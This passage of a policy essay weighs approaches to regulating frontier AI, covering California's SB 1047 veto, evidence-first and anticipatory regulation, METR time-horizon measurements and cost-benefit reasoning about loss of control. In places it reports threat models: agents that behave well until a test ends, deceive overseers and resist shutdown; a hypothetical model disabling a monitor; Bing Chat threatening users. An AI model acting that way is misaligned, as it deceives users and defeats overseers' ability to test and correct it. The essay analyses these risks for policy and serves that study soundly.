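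The firm also argued that the thresholds would soon catch start-ups, but it misread the bill. It counted three existing models whose total training had used more than 3 × 10^25 operations, but the bill applied that figure to the compute used in fine-tuning a model that was already covered. Midha's own point that better algorithms let smaller models match today's largest ones suggests instead that the thresholds would miss dangerous models.

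### Anthropic and enforcement before harm

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had a narrower objection: it accepted that the state should address catastrophic risks, but opposed letting officials enforce safety standards before any harm had occurred. It argued that developers were still working out good practice and that a regulator might write the wrong practice into law. It preferred to hold companies liable if a catastrophe happened and their precautions had been poor. The legislature partly adopted this approach by tying the large fines to actual harm or an imminent threat. VentureBeat reported that, after the amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs".

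Liability after the event has an advantage when nobody knows the best precautions, because each company can choose its own and has a reason to choose well. But what a company can pay limits the deterrent. A hypothetical developer worth $50 billion would lose no more from a $500 billion disaster than from a $50 billion one. After a strict loss of control, there might be no court to sue in. Anthropic's approach therefore suits deviation and the smaller bounded events, and becomes less adequate as the feared harm grows.

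### What the veto message said

Newsom accepted in his veto message that AI could be dangerous. He wrote that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that bad actors should face severe consequences. He also disagreed that California had no role in addressing national security risks. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), OpenAI had argued that federal action was more appropriate for such risks.

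One of his three complaints was that the bill sorted models by size, so the public might feel safe while a smaller, specialised model proved equally or more dangerous. This was a fair criticism of compute thresholds, but it is a better argument for a broader law or a capability threshold than for no law.

Newsom also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used. It would have applied strict standards to a large model's "most basic functions" regardless of whether the model made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. The danger from lending or hiring software does depend mostly on where it is used. The setting also matters for loss of control, because it determines what a system has the opportunity to do. But a general-purpose model may move between settings within hours, and some of the riskiest uses may be inside the company that built it.

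Newsom's last complaint was that the bill was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". Such an analysis provides evidence about where capabilities are heading, and so about models that do not exist yet. He therefore accepted in principle that a well-founded forecast could justify a law, even before anyone had been harmed or any model could escape control. This puts him closer to the anticipatory approach than the veto suggests.

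Elsewhere in the message he seemed to set a stricter standard, praising federal work on "demonstrable risks" and saying that California's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Researchers can demonstrate that a deepfake fools voters, but they cannot demonstrate a risk from a model that has not yet been trained in the same way. He also never said what a trajectory analysis would have to show. Bengio and colleagues later reported an analysis of this kind, the trend in the length of tasks that agents can complete. It gives a direction and a speed, but a governor would still have to decide which point on the curve calls for a shutdown duty. Without such a point, legislators could not know when they had met his standard.

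In a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener said the governor had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He called any suggestion that it lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", and pointed out that the companies themselves acknowledged the risks and that nobody could enforce their voluntary promises. In his newsletter thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz found it hard to reconcile Newsom's demand for safety protocols with his veto of a bill whose main effect was to require them.

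Wiener's reply does not fully answer the objection. Yoshua Bengio had called the bill "a positive and reasonable step" in Fortune (2024). Support from scientists like him and Hinton shows that serious experts believed the forecast, but it does not provide the analysis Newsom wanted. Still, Newsom could have commissioned that analysis while the bill was before the legislature, and Wiener complained that the governor's office had raised none of this while there was still time to amend the bill.

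Newsom announced that Li and other experts would help the state produce the missing analysis (Axios, *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill*, 2024). Li had vocally opposed the bill, and her AI start-up, World Labs, had raised $230 million (Fortune, 2024).

### The case for evidence first

Five days before the veto, Li and 16 other researchers had published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024), a more careful argument for the standard that Newsom seemed to want. They proposed that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence for the risk. They feared that major legislation passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They described their position as a third way between strong regulation against extreme risks and no regulation at all.

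In its best form this is a sliding scale, on which a cheap and reversible rule needs only modest evidence and an expensive or permanent one needs a great deal. The inequality from earlier shows why that is reasonable. Rearranged, it gives the probability that the danger must exceed before a rule pays for itself:

p > C / (r × D).

In the $30 billion scenario, a rule that would halve the loss and cost society $15 million is worthwhile if the probability of the danger is above one in a thousand. If the rule costs $1.5 billion, the probability must exceed one in ten. The same scientific evidence could therefore justify a duty to report incidents but not a ban on releasing models.

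Bommasani and colleagues also wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. If a hypothetical poisoner has a 2% chance of success with a search engine and a 3% chance with a chatbot, the chatbot's marginal risk is one percentage point. The comparison stops legislators from blaming AI for dangers that would exist without it, and can help them find better remedies. If most of the danger existed before chatbots, controls on the sale of poisons may save more lives than controls on chatbots.

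The legislature had accepted a similar principle for dangerous information, since SB 1047 excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. People still disagreed about who had to measure the marginal risk and whether the law should wait for the result. Martin Casado, another partner at Andreessen Horowitz, argued that lawmakers should depart from existing regulation only once they understood the marginal risks.

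The concept of marginal risk is much less useful for resolving disputes about loss of control. A search engine cannot resist a shutdown, so there is almost no existing danger to subtract. Computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, are a partial exception. Nearly all of the risk is therefore marginal, and the two sides still disagree about how probable loss of control is.

Bommasani and colleagues expected "significantly more powerful and risky" models in the near future. They wanted an early-warning system as soon as possible, with laboratory tests for dangerous abilities and reports of real incidents after release. They also proposed a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, with policy responses chosen in advance. People who disagree about whether a model will soon, or ever, be able to copy itself to other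 computers could still agree today on what the law should do if one does. Sceptics would give up little by accepting a rule they expect never to apply.

But the paper did not define which policies count as highly committal or specify how high the standard should be. It cited the dispute over SB 1047 as an example of a lack of consensus, without specifying how committal the bill was. A reader could take the paper as an argument for passing the bill's reporting duties at once or for passing nothing.

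### The reply: who produces the evidence

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) accepted that evidence is indispensable. But they worried that demanding too much of it before acting makes it harder to obtain, because the companies best placed to produce it may not want to.

Their example was Bing Chat, an assistant that Microsoft announced in February 2023. It sometimes became aggressive and threatened users. Nobody was hurt, but researchers would have learned much from an account of the technical and management decisions behind the behaviour. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published such an account.

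Companies also shape research that looks independent. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2023. Casper and colleagues also cited a finding that a large majority of the computer science academics studied had at some point worked for big technology companies or taken their money. They noted that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* did not disclose the company ties of five of its 17 authors, including Li.

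A second source of bias is that some harms are much easier to measure than others, so a policy based on the available evidence will tend to focus on those. Researchers can readily spot a language model's openly hostile remarks about a group and train it to stop, while subtler prejudices in its word associations remain. Standard tests can also mislead. One review that Casper and colleagues cited found that many safety tests mostly reflected a model's general capability.

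Events without precedent are the hardest to measure. The space shuttle Challenger had made nine successful flights before it exploded in 1986, and Casper and colleagues argue that this record helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. The record was weak evidence of safety, because a shuttle with a 28% chance of failing on each flight would still complete nine in a row about one time in 20. A few years without a loss of control are similarly weak evidence about new models, especially since each generation can do things that the last could not.

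Casper and colleagues set a 2024 letter against SB 1047 beside two older statements about tobacco and global warming, and asked readers to guess which quotation came from which debate. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action. In the 2024 letter, sent to Newsom, Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress said there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models cause mass casualties.

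The comparison gives good reason to be wary of companies' motives, but it is a poor guide to whether AI is dangerous. Casper and colleagues picked dangers that turned out to be real, and a list of feared dangers that came to nothing would suggest the opposite. The tobacco industry was also casting doubt on harm that had already begun, since cigarettes were killing people in 1965. Loss of control has caused no such deaths for companies to hide. They can still hide early signs of it, such as a model that evaded its monitors in an internal test, which is a reason to require disclosure.

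The demand for evidence can also block rules against present harms. Casper and colleagues quoted Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, who called action on AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem" because he saw no massive evidence of it. Evidence-first policy therefore differs from the present-limits approach. Someone who supports strict hiring rules but opposes SB 1047 for lack of evidence may soon face the same objection to those hiring rules.

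### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers can do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation limits how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues concede that poor understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, since these supply the missing knowledge.

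They listed 15 such measures. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States one, a government institute for AI safety. SB 1047 would have given California some version of at least eight:

| Measure proposed by Casper and colleagues | Provision in SB 1047 |
|---|---|
| Internal risk assessments | Developers test for critical harm before release and keep records that let others repeat the tests |
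| Independent assessments | Outside auditors check compliance every year from 2026 |
| Plans to reduce risk | Developers write and follow a safety protocol |
| Documented shutdown procedures | Developers build a shutdown capability and describe when they would use it |
| Access to documents | The public sees an edited protocol, and the attorney general can see all of it |
| Comparison in court | Courts can consider how a developer's protocol compares with those of its peers |
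| Protection for whistleblowers | Developers may not silence or punish employees who report dangers |
| Incident reports | Developers report safety incidents within 72 hours |

This makes the veto harder to defend on evidence-first grounds. The bill's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk was a substantive restriction, and one can argue that it came too early. But the veto also blocked the tests, audits and incident reports that a trajectory analysis could have used. California's governor cannot veto part of an ordinary bill, so Newsom had to accept or reject the whole bill. He could still have asked for a version with only the reporting duties.

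Process rules also address one of the criticisms of compute thresholds. A badly placed threshold can do serious damage if it determines who may release a model, but if it determines only who must register and report, the risk is that some companies will do unnecessary paperwork, a risk Casper and colleagues call "practically negligible".

Andreessen Horowitz had warned that companies facing legal penalties would hire lawyers to list every conceivable danger, until the list was useless. The firm cited research on financial reporting in which analysts made worse decisions once companies disclosed more than a certain amount. Casper and colleagues observe that lawyers already advise firms not to write dangers down, because an opponent may use the document in court. They think mandatory records would overcome this, but such records may instead become bland unless an auditor or regulator has the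 skill to see what they omit.

### Where the two camps agree

By 2025 the two camps had moved close together. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues had already favoured incident reports and more transparency, and thought a registry of capable models might help. The following year much of the same group urged governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to publish more about their safety practices, and protect outside researchers from lawsuits. Like Casper and colleagues, they warned that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries had used uncertainty to delay action. This time they also listed their company ties. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the experts Newsom had appointed agreed that evidence includes prediction as well as observed harm. Later that year California passed SB 53, a transparency law.

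So both camps want laws that produce evidence before anyone has proved the danger, which is further than Midha or Ng wanted to go in 2024. They still disagree about how soon to act. In 2024 Bommasani and colleagues wanted rigorous studies of which models transparency rules should cover, because they saw no solid evidence behind the existing compute thresholds. Casper and colleagues would start with the imperfect thresholds and correct them later. Casper and colleagues have the better argument on reporting duties, because a badly set threshold would do little harm and the reports would help to correct it.

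Neither camp settled what the law should do if the reports stay ambiguous. A company might disclose that its model disabled a monitor in three tests out of a thousand, and that its engineers cannot tell whether a faulty test was the cause. That disclosure would satisfy every reporting duty on the list, but legislators would still have to decide whether the company may release the model.

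## The argument for acting before the danger can be shown

Writers who favour the anticipatory approach would count an ambiguous test result against the developer. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, wrote that society cannot consider powerful new frontier systems "safe unless proven unsafe". They would require the developer to show that its plans keep risks within acceptable limits. For example, a company whose model had disabled a monitor in three tests out of a thousand would have to find the cause before release, or show that the model could not do serious harm without the monitor.

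*Science* published the article in May 2024. Its 25 authors, including Stuart Russell and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, conceded that current systems lacked important capabilities and that nobody knew how long developing them would take. They still held that "the costs of being unprepared far outweigh those of premature preparation". They wrote that society took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and that decades could be too long for AI.

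They proposed laws whose requirements take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress is slow. Governments should be ready to license the development of exceptionally capable systems, restrict their autonomy in key roles, and halt work on them if worrying abilities appear. Developers would have to present a safety case, a structured argument like those used in aviation, with claims that outsiders can check and refute. Like Bommasani and colleagues' blueprint, milestones allow people with different forecasts to accept the same law. Sceptics also lose little from the burden of proof, because the developer of a weak model can easily show that it is safe.

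### What tests can miss

Milestones only work if somebody notices when a model reaches one. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned that tests can demonstrate a dangerous ability but cannot reliably rule one out, because a model that fails a test may succeed in a slightly different setting or after later improvements. Suppose a law requires strict security once a model can copy itself to another computer. A model might fail the test, then succeed a month later when a customer gives it better tools. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues suggested allowing a large safety margin, which could mean applying the law once a model completes most of the steps needed to copy itself. Better tests would allow a smaller margin.

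*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), which Bengio and Russell also co-wrote, went further. It concerns long-term planning agents, which choose actions for their effects far into the future. Developers can produce such agents by reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a system for good results. If people can withhold the reward, a capable enough agent has an incentive to remove them from the process. Other long-term planners have a similar incentive to deceive people and thwart their control, because an agent cannot pursue a distant goal once someone switches it off.

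An agent that recognises a test does best by behaving well until the test is over, so testers learn little from its good behaviour. They could learn more by giving it a real chance to escape, but then the test would be unsafe. Cohen and colleagues concluded that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and should tightly control the resources needed to build them.

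The reasoning is strong for an agent that fits the description. But a regulator has to know which agents are "sufficiently capable", and if an agent can hide its abilities, tests may not settle that either. The regulator would then have to use proxies such as compute. The ban also has no obvious end, since good behaviour in tests would never count in a model's favour. It might end if researchers learned to read a model's aims from its internal workings. But according to Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, researchers had so far been able to test large models only by trial and error. Their proposal is easier to defend as law, because it gives a developer some way to succeed.

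### The evidence dilemma

The first full *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), which drew on 96 experts, attributes the evidence dilemma to AI progress that is sometimes so fast and unexpected that policymakers must act without a large body of scientific evidence. Waiting for more evidence could make it impossible to reduce the risk.

Lawmakers do not face this dilemma with AI risks for which there is already evidence of harm. By January 2025 researchers had established that AI was causing scams, biased outputs and privacy violations. On loss of control, Bengio reported that experts broadly agreed that systems at the time lacked the necessary capabilities. They disagreed about the next several years, with some considering loss of control implausible and others considering it likely.

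An unexpected advance came before the report was published. After the experts stopped writing on 5 December 2024, OpenAI shared results from a new model, o3, which far outperformed earlier models on several of the hardest tests of programming and reasoning. In a note added to the report, Bengio wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on an abstract reasoning test that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought was out of reach.

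o3's high score on a reasoning test surprised Bengio, even though he was leading the main international review of AI safety. The score does not show that o3 could escape human control, and Bengio cautioned that there was no public information yet about what it could do in the real world. But his surprise is some evidence against Schneier's expectation in 2023 that people would see new security risks coming long before they arrived.

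Bengio described two kinds of scheme that may ease the dilemma. One triggers specific safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, and the other requires developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model. The first kind depends on the evidence of risk appearing early enough.

### Warning time and legislative time

Let W be the warning time, from the day the evidence persuades lawmakers to the day the danger arrives. Let T be the time the law needs, including drafting, votes, entry into force and the months companies take to comply. Waiting works only if

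W > T.

California provides one estimate of T. Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. After the governor vetoed it, the state passed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, about 23 months after Wiener introduced the first bill. The veto caused much of that delay, and legislators frightened by a serious incident might act within weeks. But SB 53 is milder than Wiener's original bill, and an emergency vote cannot speed up the engineering that a shutdown duty may require.

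A legislature can shorten T by passing a law in advance that takes effect when a model reaches a capability milestone. Only the time for compliance then remains. This is probably the best practical argument for the anticipatory approach. Such a law costs companies little before the milestone, and nobody has to guess when a model will reach it.

W is much harder to estimate, because nobody knows which combination of abilities would make escape possible. But researchers can measure how much models change while a legislature is at work.

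### How far agents advance in 23 months

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the best-known measure of this kind. Kwa, Bloom and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. Agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six times each, and METR fits a curve to the results. It can be written as

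P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human expert needs, P(t) is the agent's chance of success, and β determines how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon h is the value of t at which the chance is exactly one half. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. It succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

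If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months. At the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months, it grows about 10-fold in the 23 months that California took. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which makes the growth about 54-fold. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, with wide margins of error, which makes it about 230-fold. At the slowest of these rates, an agent that could manage one-hour tasks when the bill appeared would manage ten-hour tasks when the law took effect. At the middle rate, it would manage tasks longer than a working week.

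*METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay prompted by *Time Horizon 1.1*, predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable part of spending on compute. But forecasters have also underestimated progress. In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra guessed that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts already felt much too conservative.

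The 12-hour figure had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was also compatible with almost no progress. METR had too few long tasks for a more precise estimate, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's newest assessment, came out on 20 November and included much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that requires judgment. METR staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Even there, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach a level that METR calls "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

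The speed of growth is better established than the length of any model's horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a single mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The timing argument depends on the speed of growth, so these problems do not weaken it much.

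A larger problem is that the horizon does not measure how close a model is to escaping control. It is also not the length of time an agent can work unsupervised. The test tasks are tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and, in the original suite, automatic scoring. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out that METR's chart does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover. It does not cover a model's propensity to resist control or the access a company gives its agents.

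Equal multiples of a time horizon also don't mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks lasting between two and 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A 54-fold increase means that lawmakers will face very different models by the time their law takes effect, but it doesn't show that those models will be dangerous.

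Warning time could also shrink if AI speeds up AI research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR studied this at Anthropic in October 2026 and found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the pace of progress doubles, 30 months of warning become 15, which is too short for a legislature that needs 23.

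The public cannot check much of the basis for this finding. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but W starts only when lawmakers are persuaded, and they cannot be persuaded by evidence they never see.

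### A loss that nobody can undo

No legislature could pass a better law after a strict loss of control, so waiting for the first case means accepting that loss in full.

The earlier inequality showed when a rule pays for itself. A slightly different one compares acting now with acting later. A rule adopted today has an advantage only if the danger arrives before a later law would have done, so acting now is better on average if

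p × e × L > c.

Here p is the chance that the danger arrives before the law does, e is the share of the loss that an early rule would prevent, L is the size of the loss, and c is the extra cost of having the rule early. Suppose the loss is $10 trillion, roughly a tenth of what the world produces in a year, and an early rule would prevent 30% of it at an extra cost of $5 billion. The break-even value of p is $5 billion divided by $3 trillion, or about 0.17%. These numbers are illustrative, and the table shows how the break-even value changes with them.

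| Assumption changed | Chance needed to justify acting now |
|---|---|
| None | 0.17% |
| Loss of $1 trillion | 1.7% |
| Loss of $30 billion | 56% |
| Rule prevents 3% of the loss | 1.7% |
| Rule costs $50 million | 0.0017% |
| Rule costs $500 billion | 17% |
| Loss and effectiveness ten times smaller, cost ten times larger | Over 100%, so never |

The $5 billion rule is a poor bet against a loss of $30 billion, the least costly scenario that Stix and colleagues priced, and lawmakers would do better to wait or find a cheaper rule. For a $10 trillion danger, a reporting duty that costs $50 million is worth adopting even if the chance is one in 60,000, but a moratorium that costs $500 billion is worth adopting only if the chance is at least one in six. Like evidence-first policy in its best form, the irreversibility argument therefore supports cheap preparation much more strongly than it supports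 halting development.

It also depends heavily on e, which advocates of early rules discuss less than p or L. Nobody has tested a safeguard on a model that can escape control, so a shutdown procedure that works on today's agents might prevent most of the loss or almost none of it.

### Whether probabilities can guide policy

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who later wrote "AI as Normal Technology", reject this use of the probability p. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that all three fail for extinction caused by AI.

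An insurer estimates the risk of a car crash from past crashes among similar drivers. No such record exists for extinction caused by AI, and the comparisons that people propose, such as the industrial revolution or the extinction of animal species, provide no evidence about whether anyone will lose control of a highly capable system. Scientists can estimate the risk from a giant asteroid without having observed such an impact, because they understand the physics and have counted thousands of small impacts. No comparable theory exists for AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor call the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

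Their main evidence is a months-long forecasting tournament in late 2022 in which participants tried to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. The estimates of the highest quarter of AI experts were at least 100 times those of the lowest quarter of forecasting specialists.

A good record on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of skill with very small probabilities, so it does not show whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Establishing that the first is better would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method and about a trillion with another. Someone who says 1% when the truth is one in a million could still appear to be an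 excellent forecaster.

They also argue that a democratic state cannot legitimately restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject, especially when the burden falls much more heavily on some people than on others. They give restrictions on open models as an example.

With some crude assumptions, we can put the tournament's estimates into the inequality. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the AI experts' 3% comes to about 0.07% over 23 months, and the forecasting specialists' 0.38% to about 0.009%. Both are below the 0.17% required to justify the $5 billion rule if the loss is $10 trillion, but extinction would cost far more than that. If the loss is $100 trillion, the required probability falls to 0.017%, and the rule is justified on the experts' estimate but not on the specialists'. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right about this rule, because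 the decision depends on a difference between estimates that nobody can resolve.

The difference matters less for other rules. A doctoral researcher whom Marcus quoted in his newsletter suggests setting the decision threshold first, because people in policy debates care about such probabilities only when they affect specific decisions. If the loss would be $100 trillion, the $50 million reporting duty is worth its cost when the chance of that loss is at least about one in 600,000, and both groups of forecasters give estimates well above that. The $500 billion moratorium requires a chance of at least 1.7%, and both groups' estimates are well below that. Lawmakers can use a very unreliable estimate if the whole plausible range falls on one side of the threshold.

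Narayanan and Kapoor end up close to this position. They want policies that suit a range of risk estimates and help on balance even if the risk is negligible. They also think AI milestones are easier to forecast than extinction, which offers some support for laws tied to milestones. But they add that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk. One reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that a restriction would increase it. The reader also asked whether policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. A rule chosen only because it does no harm if AI is safe might well not help if AI is dangerous.

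### An argument that could justify almost any rule

If the loss is large enough, p × e × L exceeds any cost. Someone who counts future generations might value the loss at $10 quadrillion, and then a chance of only one in 600,000 would be enough to justify the $5 billion rule. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God, however unlikely he is to exist, because the penalty for wrongly disbelieving is infinite. They also note that governments put little effort into guarding against alien invasions.

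The objection is right about arguments that rely on L alone. Someone could defend a ban on open models because no developer can recall a dangerous copy, and someone else could defend a subsidy for open models because defenders will need them. Either measure might prevent a catastrophe. A larger L strengthens both arguments equally, so it cannot help a legislature choose between them. The choice depends on e, including whether it is positive or negative, and estimating e requires evidence about how each measure would work.

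For loss of control, unlike an alien invasion, researchers can measure several of the abilities that escape would require and track their improvement. They can also test parts of a proposed safeguard, such as whether a shutdown reaches every copy of a model. A legislature could require evidence of this sort as a minimum standard of plausibility before it multiplies a probability by $10 trillion. If spending the $5 billion on pandemic preparation instead would save more lives, the legislature should reject the rule even though it passes its own cost-benefit test.

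### Early rules that are hard to remove

If legislators write a law before they understand the danger, they may choose a bad test. Suppose a legislature had decided in 2025 to impose strict duties once a model's time horizon passed 24 hours. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 would have included that limit, so the company and the regulator could each have cited the same measurement in court to support its side. A model below the limit would have seemed officially safe, regardless of its other abilities.

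Early rules can also protect the largest companies. If compliance costs $5 million a year, a company that earns $10 billion a year spends 0.05% of its income on it, while one that earns $20 million spends 25%. The large company may defend the rule even after everyone else has stopped believing in it. This harm is left out of c if a legislature counts only what companies spend on compliance.

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues anticipated part of this. They wanted institutions with enough expertise and authority to act quickly, so that countries could avoid inflexible laws. They also wanted to spare small, predictable models and low-risk academic research from undue bureaucracy. An agency could replace the 24-hour limit within months, while a legislature might need years. But an agency that depends on the leading companies for its experts and data may write tests that suit them. An expiry date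 gives the legislature a regular chance to drop a bad rule, but lobbyists can also use each renewal to try to end a useful one.

### When waiting keeps more options open

Option value is what a person gains by keeping a choice open until more is known. Supporters of early action often cite it, because an irreversible disaster closes off every later choice. Option value can also favour waiting, because a law may use up money and political support that a better law would need later.

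Suppose a legislature can choose between two rules. Each costs $5 billion to adopt, only one works, and lawmakers will learn from research which one within a year. If they guess now, they have an even chance of choosing the rule that works and gaining protection during that year. If they guess wrong, they must pay another $5 billion to switch, so guessing costs $2.5 billion more on average than waiting. With the earlier figures for loss and effectiveness, guessing is worthwhile if the chance of disaster within the year exceeds 0.17%.

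Now suppose that governments cannot switch rules later, because the first rule has acquired powerful defenders. A wrong guess then also removes the protection in every later year. Guessing now makes sense only if the disaster is more likely in the coming year than in all later years combined. In that case, someone who thinks loss of control is possible but distant should wait, however large the loss. The ability to repeal a rule therefore matters as much here as the probability of the danger, and people who want early rules have good reason to make them easy to replace.

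The example also assumes that waiting a year will provide the answer. If Casper and colleagues are right that companies are reluctant to produce evidence, waiting may not provide it unless a law requires companies to produce that evidence.

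## 2025: the argument for regulating AI as an ordinary technology

In 2025 the American and British governments dropped much of the language of the Bletchley summit. They did so mostly for economic and strategic reasons, rather than because they had concluded that the feared capabilities were not coming. Of the officials involved, only the White House adviser David Sacks made an extended argument based on how AI systems were developing.

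### The political turn

On 11 February Vice President JD Vance told the AI Action Summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". He said the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety" (The Washington Times, 2025). Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: making American AI the global gold standard, avoiding excessive regulation, keeping ideological bias out of AI, and helping workers share in the growth. He compared AI to the steam engine and warned that too much regulation could kill the industry (Adamson and Madhani, *JD Vance says AI is 'on par with the invention of the steam engine'*, 2025).

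These are economic and strategic aims, and someone who expected AI to become uncontrollable could share all four. Vance predicted that AI "will never replace human beings", according to Boston Global Forum's *Four Pillars Roundup*, but he was talking about jobs. He also said he did not mean that all safety concerns "go out the window" (quoted in Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*).

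Three days later Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said in a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It wanted to protect national security and to raise public confidence in AI so that the economy would grow. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

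The release did not suggest that AI would stay too weak to escape control. On 24 February the government told Parliament that risks might come "from the models themselves" and that Britain could not safely ignore them, as Parallel Parliament (2025) records. The institute did rule out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. The renaming therefore marked a move further from the critics who had protested before Bletchley, without any reduction in the institute's concern about loss of control.

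In May the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules would slow American companies in their competition with China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Justifying a ten-year ban also requires predicting that no danger will arise in that time which states could handle better than Congress. The ban did not follow the present-limits approach either, because it would have blocked state rules on hiring software as well as rules on frontier models.

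Sacks did make a claim about capability in August, when he wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong" to predict a rapid takeoff, in which the leading model improves itself and leaves all others behind. His evidence, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), was that the leading models scored about the same on benchmarks, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising in different skills. He thought this situation, with five major companies competing, was the best for America, but added that it "could change" (Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025)).

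His observations count against a takeoff that had already begun, but they are weak evidence about a later one. In *AI 2027*, the best-known takeoff scenario, progress accelerates sharply only around the time that AI automates AI research, which nobody thought had happened by August 2025. Close competition also does not show that people can control any of the competing models. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 Sacks was warning that pessimism could lose America the AI race, which is again a strategic argument.

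### Three speeds of progress

None of these officials explained why very capable AI would stay under control. Narayanan and Kapoor tried to in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They do not mean that AI is trivial, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

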